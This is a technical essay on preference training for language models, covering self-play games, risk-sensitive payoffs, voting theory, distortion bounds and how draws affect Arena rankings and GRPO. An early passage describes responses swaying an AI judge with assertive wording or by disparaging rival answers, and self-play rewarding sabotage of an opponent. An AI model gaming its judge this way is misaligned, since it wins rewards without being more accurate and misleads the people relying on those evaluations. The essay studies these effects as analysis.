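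But comparing two responses cancels anything they share, including things that matter to the user. In the spreadsheet and painkiller examples, the 17-point gap between the two pairs disappears, just as the strict rater's deduction does. A firm can usually treat the shared part of its salespeople's results as luck, since none of them caused the recession, but a model causes the shared part of its own responses. In self-play, both responses come from the same model, so if it has learned a wrong dose, both are likely to contain it.

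Lazear and Rosen's firm also makes two choices that an ordinary preference game leaves out. It can set a larger gap between prizes when output is more valuable, while a win in the preference game earns the same amount on a medical question as on a spelling correction. It also chooses the level of the prizes, which must be high enough for workers to accept the job and low enough for the firm to cover its costs. Whether the contest is worth holding depends on that level, which can't be inferred from the gap. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected could help set the gap, but not the level.

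Relative pay also gives workers a reason to harm each other. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear models workers who can spend effort on lowering a rival's output as well as on raising their own. A bigger gap between prizes encourages both. He concludes that firms should pay workers more equally when those workers depend on each other's help or can easily damage each other's work. The danger is smaller when workers rarely meet. It is also smaller when there are many of them, because harming one rival out of a hundred barely improves a worker's chances of winning.

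In most preference training, one response can't sabotage another in this way because the model writes each separately. However, a response can affect how the judge sees its rival, for example by including a warning that other answers to the question are unreliable. The assertive rewriting that changed so many verdicts for Tripathi and colleagues similarly influenced the judge, making responses more likely to win without making them more accurate. Competing agents that shared files or tools could interfere with each other more directly.

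If a model could sabotage its opponent, playing against a copy of itself wouldn't stop it from learning to do so. Self-play updates the model as if the opponent were fixed, so it would reward a tactic that lowered the opponent's chances. Both copies would then use the tactic, and each would still win half the time, but both responses would be worse. The same happens to Lazear's workers when they are equally matched. One advantage of self-play is that the copies can't agree to put in less effort, as human workers might, because training rewards whatever beats the current version of the model. But this only ensures that the model keeps trying to win.

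### Changing what a loss costs

Someone who accepts these criticisms could still keep the game and change its payoffs. Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason why the win probability p should be the only payoff to consider. They propose games in which each player receives the average of h(p), where h can again be any increasing function. With the logarithmic payoff, the total falls as the match becomes more one-sided:

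| Chances of winning | Stronger player's payoff | Weaker player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 73% and 27% | −0.31 | −1.31 | −1.62 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.41 |
| 99% and 1% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −4.62 |

A player who goes from an even match to a 90% chance of winning gains 0.59, but one who falls to a 10% chance loses 1.61. Each player therefore has a strong reason to avoid being badly beaten on any prompt, even if that means giving up several narrow wins.

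Logarithmic payoffs can reverse the result for policies X and Y. When Y's good response is worth 9, Y wins 57% of comparisons with X under the Bradley-Terry model, but its logarithmic payoff against X is −22.4, while X's against Y is −1.8. Y's harmful response trails by 56 points, so its chance of winning is about e^−56 and its logarithmic payoff is about −56. A response that trails by a large margin gets a payoff of about minus that margin.

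However, no realistic dataset could show that a response's chance of winning is e^−56. A preference model would have to extrapolate, and the payoff would depend heavily on how it did so. The correction also fails if win probabilities don't reflect how far apart the responses are. If raters choose the better response 99% of the time, whether it leads by 1 point or by 56, Y scores −1.85 and X scores −2.77. The logarithmic game then still favors Y, which does serious harm 40% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling and medical corrections show how this could happen.

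### Games that count the worst outcomes

Horwitz and colleagues respond to the same weakness with what they call risk-sensitive preference games. They replace a response's average chance of winning with a risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One measure they use, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Another, entropic risk, counts every outcome, but the worse an outcome is, the more weight it gets.

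Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against any response the opponent gives. Another wins 95% of the time against half of the opponent's responses and 30% against the rest. The second has the higher average, 62.5%. If we count only the half of the matchups where each response does worst, the second wins 30% of the time and the first wins 60%.

Under risk measures of this kind, the two players' values generally no longer add up to a constant. Suppose a coin toss pays one player 1 or 0, and the other player pays whatever the first receives. Their payoffs always add up to 0. But the average over the worst half of outcomes is 0 for the first player and −1 for the second, so the risk-adjusted values add up to −1. This could have been a problem, because the constant sum is part of what lets one model play both sides.

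Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is still enough. Under the risk measures they use, adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk-adjusted value. Each player's win probability is 1 minus the other's, so when both apply the same risk measure, the values they assign to each response differ only by a constant. A constant doesn't affect which response is best, so both players face the same problem. With a KL penalty, the game has a single equilibrium in which they use the same policy. If the players had different attitudes to risk, training would need two models again.

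The test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with preference labels and separate labels for how harmful each response is. A trained model won a comparison only if a language model preferred its response and a separate cost model rated it safer. The table gives win rates for the ordinary method and the best-performing version with entropic risk, each on the 12.5% of prompts where that model did worst.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary game | Risk-sensitive game |
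|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| Safety and preference labels conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| Most severe harm | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Low-severity harm | 50.8% | 53.6% |

The improvement is consistent, but each figure comes from only 100 samples, and the reported uncertainty on random prompts is about ten points either way. The improvement also depends on the settings. With a weaker entropic adjustment, results for the worst quarter of prompts improved on the random and conflicting sets but fell by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the two sets sorted by severity. Success is also measured against an opponent's response, and a harmful response can still be the safer of the two.

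The main version of the method adjusts for uncertainty about what the opponent will say, but takes an ordinary average over the player's own responses. Policy X always says the same thing, so there is no uncertainty to adjust for when Y plays against it. If raters always choose the response with the higher worth, Y still scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Horwitz and colleagues' wider framework can also apply risk measures to prompts, groups of raters and sampled responses, which would give developers other ways to emphasize bad cases. But developers would still need a way to identify those cases, and the main version defines a bad case as one in which the response is likely to lose.

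### Two good responses or two harmful ones

If payoffs come from preference probabilities alone, none of these games distinguishes the spreadsheet pair from the painkiller pair, and neither does the ordinary game. Risk measures don't help either. If the opponent gives the two responses equally often, a measure that counts only the one that is harder to beat values the better response at 50% and the other at 27% on both prompts.

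The payoff must depend partly on the response itself. Dehghani and colleagues describe an earlier model of competing search engines by David Kempe and Brendan Lucier, in which a page satisfies the user only if it appears above a certain position. If the engines earn money only from users they satisfy, competition preserves at least half of the best possible value. If they earn money from everyone who chooses them, it can preserve as little as about 1/n of that value, where n is the number of pages, depending on how users choose between engines. The engines compete in both cases, but in the first they earn nothing from a user they attract but fail to satisfy.

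A developer could do something similar with the harm labels from Safe RLHF, by subtracting a penalty from a player's payoff whenever its response is harmful. The payoffs would then total less when both responses are harmful than when both are safe. But the developer can keep the sum constant by also adding each player's penalty to the opponent's payoff, as Munos and colleagues do with the KL penalty. This doesn't change which policy is best, because a player can't control the opponent's penalty.

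Suppose raters prefer the lower painkiller dose to a refusal 80% of the time. In the ordinary game, the Nash policy names the lower dose. Now suppose a harmful response, including the lower dose, gives half a point to its opponent. Against the lower dose, a refusal then scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the dose scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The payoffs still add up to 1, but the Nash policy now refuses.

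## What voting theory says about relative and absolute evaluation

In most of the examples so far, people were assumed to agree on how good each response is. When they disagree, a developer has to combine their judgments into one policy, much as an election combines votes. Voting theorists disagree about whether the result should depend only on how voters rank the options or also on how good they think each one is.

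Suppose 100 people choose between responses A and B, which they value on a scale from 0 to 1. All of them value B at 0.9, but 51 value A at 1 and the other 49 value A at 0. A wins the vote by 51 to 49, even though choosing it over B gains each person in the majority only 0.1 and loses each person in the minority 0.9. The average value of A is 0.51, compared with 0.90 for B.

### From Condorcet to maximal lotteries

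The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, held that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Such an option is now called the Condorcet winner. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking, which picks the option with the highest average win rate against the rest. Both methods are relative, but they can pick different winners, and Condorcet's method picks none if, among three options, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

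Germain Kreweras suggested a way out in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. If no single option beats all the others, a random mixture of options can still avoid losing to any of them. Let M(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A mixture p is a maximal lottery if, for every other mixture q,

average of M(x, y) ≥ 0, where x is drawn from p and y from q

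Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals, here called P, Q, R and S. The delegates prefer P to Q by 70 to 30, Q to R by 55 to 45, and R to P by 55 to 45. S loses to both P and R by 90 to 10 and beats Q by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery selects P and Q with probability one-sixth each and R with probability two-thirds. Among these three, each proposal's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P's large win over Q increases the probability of R, which beats P. Kreweras's original version used only the winner of each contest and would give P, Q and R a third each. Borda's rule would choose P, which averages 68% of the vote across its three contests.

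The Nash policy follows the same rule as a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no KL penalty (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The margin M(x, y) equals 2 × P(x ≻ y) − 1, so one policy's average margin over another is at least zero exactly when its win rate is at least one half.

The same survey shows that ordinary reward modeling behaves like Borda's rule. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so ranking responses by score also ranks them by average win rate. Without a KL penalty, RLHF then always gives the Borda winner. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with a single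 majority label, which turns the method into Copeland's rule, where the response that wins the most pairwise contests is the winner.

Choosing between RLHF and Nash learning is partly a choice between Borda and Condorcet. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the difference in a simulation where group preferences over three colors form a cycle. A language model trained toward the maximal lottery named each color about a third of the time, while one trained by RLHF always named the same color.

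### The axioms in favor of maximal lotteries

Voting theorists often judge a rule by its axioms, the general conditions it satisfies. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, use two:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of one option must not change the probability of the other options. The variants share that option's probability in the same proportions as if voters were choosing only among them.

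The second condition matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response that recommends the train to one that recommends the bus. Sampling then produces a clumsier version of the bus response, which everyone ranks just below the original. The train response wins 60% of comparisons against each bus response. The original bus response wins 40% against the train response and 100% against its clumsier version, an average of 70%. If all pairs are equally common, a reward model will rank the original bus response first, even though no rater's preference between the original two responses has changed, while the maximal lottery will still choose the train response.

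Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule meets both conditions without using chance. Among rules that can use chance, only maximal lotteries meet both, given mild technical requirements such as continuity. The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the result to a finite number of voters. The proof still assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, which is more natural for text than for candidates in an election.

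Maximal lotteries also choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and never choose an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. Reward models can fail the second condition. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that computes scores from a fixed set of features can rank a response above one that every rater prefers. Because the model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, it may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit the others better. Halpern and colleagues also note that the protection against copies is limited, since adding a near-copy of a response can still change the maximal lottery if raters treat the two slightly differently.

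Many people would object to choosing a president by lottery. Brandl and colleagues reply that their rule uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that real elections usually have one. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. They consider lotteries more suitable for repeated decisions, such as where a group of coworkers should have lunch. A model that answers the same question for thousands of people also makes a repeated decision, but each person usually sees only one draw.

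These axioms specify how the result should change when voters or options change. Their only input is each voter's ranking, so they don't account for how good an option is. For the 100 people choosing between A and B, the maximal lottery selects A with certainty, and it would still do so if the minority valued A at 0.89 instead of 0.

### Arrow's theorem and two ways around it

Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result about combining rankings in 1951. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked which rules have two properties. The first is that if everyone prefers x to y, the group does too. The second, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always follows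 one particular voter, has both. Borda's rule lacks the second, since a third response reversed the order of the other two in the train and bus example.

One way around the theorem is to stop requiring a group ranking. Brandl and Brandt allow the group's preferences to be cyclic and let the group choose mixtures of options as well as single options. Under their assumptions, exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats all voters equally. The rule compares two mixtures by drawing an option from each and picking a voter at random. The group prefers the mixture whose option that voter is more likely to prefer, and its favorite mixture is the maximal lottery. This is the same calculation as a win rate, so it gives the constant-sum game a foundation independent of language model training.

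But the result assumes that each voter also prefers whichever mixture is more likely to produce the option that voter likes better, regardless of how much better it is. Such a voter would prefer the earlier policy Y, which usually wins by one point but otherwise does serious harm, to the harmless policy X. Brandl and Brandt cite some experimental support for this assumption, but a user who might receive the dangerous response would have good reason to reject it. Brandl and Brandt also consider voters who weight each option's value by its probability. For these voters, Arrow's conditions are compatible with equal treatment only if every voter divides the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent between options in the same class. Approval voting is then the only rule that satisfies both.

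The other way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. If voters grade each option separately and keep those grades when other options are added or removed, a third option can't affect the order of the first two. But the grades must also be comparable between voters. Paul Samuelson conjectured, and Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved in 1977 for four or more options, that Arrow's result still holds when each voter has utilities but there is no common scale for comparing them between people. Supporters of grading therefore have to show that such comparisons are meaningful, which Arrow denied in 1951.

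### Grading options one at a time

The three best-known absolute methods require different amounts of detail from voters. In approval voting, which Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn analyzed in 1978, voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. In score voting, they give each option a number, and the highest average wins. In majority judgment, the method of Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, they give each option a verbal grade from a short list that runs from "excellent" to "to reject". Each option then receives its median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even.

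These methods give different results for the 100 people choosing between A and B:

| Method | How people vote | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | For the one they prefer | 51 | 49 | A |
| Approval voting | For anything they value above 0.5 | 51 | 100 | B |
| Score voting | Honest scores | 0.51 | 0.90 | B |
| Score voting | 1 for the one they prefer, 0 for the other | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
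| Majority judgment | Honest grades on a fine scale | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |

The fourth row illustrates the usual complaint that voters can use grades strategically. If the 51 people who slightly prefer A want it to win, they can give B a 0. Once everyone exaggerates like this, score voting becomes a majority vote, and the information about how much people care is lost. Approval voting has a similar weakness, since the same 51 people could approve only A. Brams and Fishburn showed that honesty is the best strategy in approval voting when voters see only two classes of options. Someone who sees three or more has to decide which classes to approve, and the best choice depends on which options are likely to win.

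Balinski and Laraki chose the median because it is harder to manipulate. A voter who already grades an option above its median can't raise the median by exaggerating. In the example, the minority can't lift B's median above 0.9 even by giving it 1.0, because 51 voters still grade it 0.9. But the median also ignores sincere differences in strength. A's median is 1.0 whether the other 49 voters find it slightly worse than B or useless. The result also depends on how fine the scale is. If 0.9 and 1.0 both count as "excellent", A and B tie. Majority judgment breaks ties by removing one median grade at a time from each option. After two removals, A's median drops to the bottom grade, so B wins.

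Majority judgment also fails population-consistency. Suppose three voters in one town give A grades of 0, 5 and 5 and give B three 4s, while three voters in another town give A grades of 0, 3 and 3 and give B 2, 2 and 5. A has the higher median in both towns (5 against 4, and 3 against 2). When the towns vote together, A's median is 3 and B's is 4, so B wins. Absolute grades therefore don't guarantee consistent results, which also depend on how the rule combines the grades.

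The objection that grades have no common meaning is more serious for language models than the objection about strategic grading. Paid raters usually have little reason to manipulate the result, although users who want a model to share their politics might. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and some raters may always give the top grade to the best response on the screen. Such grades are really comparisons, and adding a third response would change them. Balinski and Laraki answer that people can learn a common language of grades, as teachers and wine judges do. Detailed grade descriptions, which brought language-model judges closer to human raters in the MENLO study, are a step in that direction.

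### Rejecting every option

Some elections let voters choose "none of the above", which gives a relative method a kind of minimum standard, though its effect depends on the rules. Nevada has offered "None of These Candidates" in statewide races since 1976, but the leading named candidate wins even if that option gets the most votes. In Colombia, a majority of blank votes forces a new election with different candidates.

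Even with a "none of the above" option, a ballot that allows only one choice can hide the fact that most voters reject the leading candidate. Suppose 40 voters choose A, 35 choose B and 25 choose none of the above. If B's supporters would also rather have no one than A, 60 voters reject A, but A leads the count. A pairwise vote between A and "none" would reveal this. Majority judgment reveals it without a separate "none" option, because voters can grade any candidate "to reject", and a median grade of "to reject" means that at least half of them did.

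Maximal lotteries can include "none of the above" as an option, which works like the refusal added to the painkiller prompt. If, for each response, a majority of voters would rather receive nothing, the lottery chooses "none" with certainty.

Adding a "none" option shows whether each voter thinks a response is better or worse than nothing, but not by how much. If a response is worth 0.1 more than nothing to 60 people and 0.9 less than nothing to the other 40, it beats "none" by 60 to 40. Its average worth is (0.6 × 0.1) − (0.4 × 0.9) = −0.30, so the majority has approved a response that does harm overall.

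### What noisy votes reveal

The 51-to-49 result assumes that everyone always picks the response they value more. Real choices are less consistent, and the Bradley-Terry model describes one form this inconsistency can take. Suppose a person who values A at u and B at v chooses A with probability

σ(τ × (u − v))

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature parameter. Despite its name, a higher τ means less noise. When τ is 5, each of the 51 people who slightly prefer A chooses it with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Each of the other 49 chooses it with probability σ(−4.5), or 1.1%. A therefore wins

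0.51 × 0.622 + 0.49 × 0.011 = 0.32

of its comparisons. B now wins by about two to one, and the Nash policy always gives B. People who barely care which response they get often choose the other one, while people who care a lot almost never do, so their votes carry more weight.

At high noise levels this works almost perfectly, because the logistic curve is nearly a straight line for small gaps, which makes a response's lead in votes nearly proportional to its lead in average value. As people become more consistent, the advantage shrinks. Once τ passes about 39, the 51 people choose A more than 98% of the time, so A wins again and the developer ends up with the worse response.

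Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce the same win probabilities and still differ in which response has the higher average value, unless the curve that links value to choice is a straight line. Their proof needs only a single prompt with two responses, unlike the earlier proof about trade-offs between prompts.

### How much value comparisons can lose

Theorists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio mentioned earlier. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means a method can deliver as little as half of the best achievable average utility. Without noise, Borda's rule and every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, and even the best rule that uses chance has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

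Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that Bradley-Terry noise changes this. In their setting, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the formula above, with the same τ for everyone. The method sees an unlimited number of comparisons, but not the utilities behind them. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

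τ/2 × (1 + e^−τ) / (1 − e^−τ)

which is about τ/2 when τ is large. If each user makes two or more comparisons, the limit still applies to a large class of methods. With m responses, these are the methods that give a response no more than a 1/m chance when it loses to every other one by majority vote. RLHF and Nash learning both belong to this class.

The proof constructs an electorate in which every comparison is a tie. Suppose τ is 5 and there are 1,000 responses, one of them special. About 20% of users value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time, so the special response wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. The special response has an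 average utility of 0.199 and each of the others 0.080, a ratio of 2.5. But the votes would look the same whichever response was special, so no method can identify it except by chance. Weakening the majority's preference and shrinking the minority raises the ratio toward its limit of 2.53.

The Nash policy meets this limit exactly, and the proof takes only a few steps. The logistic curve is steepest at a tie, where its slope is L = 1/4. Its average slope between a tie and the largest possible gap is ℓ = (σ(τ) − ½)/τ, or about 0.099 when τ is 5. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

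σ(τ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ τ × (L × u − ℓ × v)

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If we take u from the Nash policy and v from that best policy, the left side is therefore at least 0 on average. It follows that

L × (average utility of the Nash policy) ≥ ℓ × (average utility of the best policy)

so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which is the limit above. The ratio L/ℓ is also the most that a vote can overstate a small gap in utility compared with the largest possible one.

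Gölz and colleagues have to apply this inequality twice to bound RLHF's distortion, which squares the factor. They also find electorates where RLHF does worse than the Nash policy at every value of τ. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their setting. The table shows the values their formulas give at three noise levels.

| τ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of the Nash policy | Distortion of RLHF or DPO without a KL penalty |
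|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

If users choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, the Nash policy's distortion is about 2.34, meaning that its average utility is always at least about 43% of the best possible. Gölz and colleagues consider this a reasonable guarantee.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

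The difference grows when training must keep the policy near a reference model. The Nash policy keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference, while RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with τ.

An example with three responses shows why. Suppose τ is 5, and 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 3% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority chooses b so reliably that b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 3.2%. If c appears in the data about 150 times as often as either of the others, these comparisons dominate the fit, and the reward model scores b higher than a. That does no harm as long as the policy can give c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, the choice is effectively between a and b, and RLHF moves the policy toward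 b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.194. The Nash policy uses the direct comparison between the two, which a wins 71% of the time.

If the developer chooses the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The examples that show this require comparison data very different from the model's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, which is closer to common practice. They also point out that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of users, and show new and highly ranked models more often. The top model could therefore be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes maximal lotteries, among other voting rules, for evaluating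 AI agents.

### What the guarantee assumes

These results are the best theoretical argument for the constant-sum game. A developer who has only one comparison from each user can't get a better worst-case guarantee than the Nash policy's. The proof depends on the game itself, because it uses the fact that no opponent can beat the Nash policy, including the policy that serves users best.

The same formula also measures the loss from seeing only people's choices. A developer who knew everyone's utilities could reach a distortion of 1, so the whole factor of 2.53 comes from that missing information. The loss grows without limit as people choose more consistently. The formula also assumes that consistency depends only on the gap in utility, and in the same way for everyone. Whitfill and Slocum's example of an obvious spelling correction breaks that assumption, because nearly every rater would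 choose the correction although it matters very little.

Like the price of competition, distortion is a ratio of nonnegative values, so it can't represent a response that does harm. It also compares a policy only with the best one available. If both available responses recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller, a policy that always chooses the response with the lower dose has a distortion of 1, the best possible score.

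One comparison per person can't show whether a tie comes from people who don't care or from two groups with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person reveal the whole mix of preferences in the population. The developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first. The time a rater takes to decide also gives information about strength of preference, and willingness-to-pay labels measure it directly.

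### Different policies for different groups

The results above assume that everyone receives responses from the same policy. Chat services often have information about their users, such as their settings and past requests, that they could use to choose responses. If a service could tell which of the 100 people prefer A, it could give A to those 51 and B to the rest, for an average value of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best single response.

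*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to groups that the developer defines in advance. Finding a Nash policy for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a user who is both a nurse and a parent can receive only one response. Treating every combination of groups separately would split the data into tiny pieces, since 20 groups can produce about a million combinations.

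Their method keeps one lottery for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of the user's groups, collects one comparison from the user, and updates each of those lotteries. With enough data, no fixed lottery can beat the resulting policy by a noticeable margin within any group. Gölz and colleagues' argument then applies to each group separately, so every group gets the same distortion limit at the same time. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

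The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want similar things. If everyone in a group has the same favorite response and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any value of τ. Grouping people by what they want removes the worst-case loss because that loss came from disagreement among voters.

The first of two experiments used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as the true utilities. The learning methods received one simulated choice per person. The choices contained no noise except in ties, a case for which the theory guarantees nothing. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, or family or work situation. In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The table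 shows the average distortion for the group that did worst.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One Nash policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The groupwise method did best in both experiments, even when the researchers added Bradley-Terry noise. In the coffee experiment, the single Nash policy raised the population's average but left the worst-off group further behind than an even mixture would have. The even mixture did badly in the second experiment because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

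Each test involved one question and at most six options, while a real assistant faces an unlimited range of prompts and responses. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and a developer with less informative groups would gain less. Measuring the distortion also required ratings. A company with only the comparisons could have trained the same policies, but it couldn't have measured how well they served each group.

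## What equally good and equally bad pairs do to ratings and training

Most of the methods discussed so far need every comparison to have a winner, but users often can't name one. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), users declare roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons a draw. Some of these users liked both answers and others disliked both. If rating systems and training methods distinguished the two kinds of draw, draws could supply some of the information about quality that a win leaves out.

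### Draws in chess and draws between chatbots

In chess, a draw is evidence that two players are about equally strong, so the Elo system gives each of them half a point and moves their ratings closer together. The two half points add up to 1, the same total as a win and a loss, so the game is still constant-sum. Suppose one model has a rating of 1200 and another 1000. The first model's expected score is 0.76. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, a draw lowers the first model's rating by 8.3 points and raises the second's by the same amount. That is slightly more than the 7.7 points the first model would have gained by winning.

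Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws between language models mean the same thing. They used 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that answer questions about images. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They did this with Elo and three other rating systems, once with the normal updates and once without updating after draws.

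Skipping the draws improved the predictions, even though the results being predicted still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a Bradley-Terry system and less than 1% for the other two. In the best case, Elo's accuracy on the image questions rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. The gains were small, but skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the draws themselves seem to have made the ratings worse.

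The draws depended more on the question than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, so the draw gives no reason to move their ratings closer together. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were noticeably rarer, by about 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

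Tang and colleagues put all draws in one category, so a question that both models answered well counts the same as one that both got wrong. Skipping draws improves the ranking but discards any information they might contain about the quality of the answers.

### The "both are bad" button

Arena's users can choose between two kinds of draw, "tie" and "both are bad". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduces a public set of 140,000 conversations that labels the two votes separately. The distinction has little effect on the site itself. After a win, the site gives the winning answer to the next two models as context. After either kind of draw, each new model continues from the answer on its own side, so a user who has just rejected both answers has to continue the conversation from them.

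The ranking has also treated ties and "both bad" votes alike. Ranking code quoted in the online discussion *Human level representation?* gives each model half a point for either vote. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the current software, which fits a Bradley-Terry model. This model uses only the differences between scores, so the scores could stay the same even if every model began to disappoint its users twice as often.

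LMArena fixes its scale by assigning one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1114. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a score of 1400 should beat Mixtral about 84% of the time. The scores don't measure whether users found either model's answers useful.

Someone in the same online discussion suggested using the lost votes by counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence against both models. This would add a fixed opponent to the ranking, much as Safe RLHF compares each response with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. Two models that often failed together would both lose points. But the suggestion covers only some of the votes, because a user who picks a winner doesn't say whether it was good enough.

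In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for that option on Judge Arena, a site where people compare models that grade other models' work. Another user agreed, complaining that there was no way to penalize both judges when they gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to work that deserved a 2. A representative of Atla, the company behind the site, replied that "A", "B" and "tie" already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would lead to requests for "both good" and "both mediocre". This is a reasonable answer if the goal is only to rank the judges, but the users wanted to grade them, and "both good" and "both mediocre" would be part of a grade.

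In the AI Engineer talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena treats the share of "both are bad" votes as a dissatisfaction rate. He counts only contests between the top 25 models, so that weak models don't inflate the figure. The rate was about 17% to 20% before reasoning models appeared. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and was about 9% in the most recent data.

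The improvement varied by subject. Dissatisfaction with answers to mathematics questions started at 25% to 27% and fell steeply, while dissatisfaction with creative writing fell less. For software questions from experts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The rates for medicine, finance and law changed much less. An Elo-style ranking of the same models would not have shown this, because it measures only how far apart the models are.

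The 9% is the share of contests in which both models failed, so the failure rate for a single model must be at least as high. If two models failed independently, each would have to fail 30% of the time to produce that share. Real failures cluster on hard questions, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 30%. Some users who dislike both answers may also vote for the less bad one, which would hide further failures. As Gostev points out, people now ask harder questions and expect more, so the rate doesn't measure progress on a fixed test.

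### When every response in a group scores the same

Training methods can lose the same information. GRPO adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the adjusted rewards are +1.73 for the successful response and −0.58 for each of the others. The adjusted rewards in every group add up to 0, so GRPO is also a zero-sum contest among a model's own responses.

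If all four fail or all four succeed, every adjusted reward is 0, so the rewards teach the model nothing. For groups of eight responses, the chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Chance that one response succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Almost never | 92% |
| 10% | 43% | Almost never | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
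| 90% | Almost never | 43% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost never | 92% | 92% |

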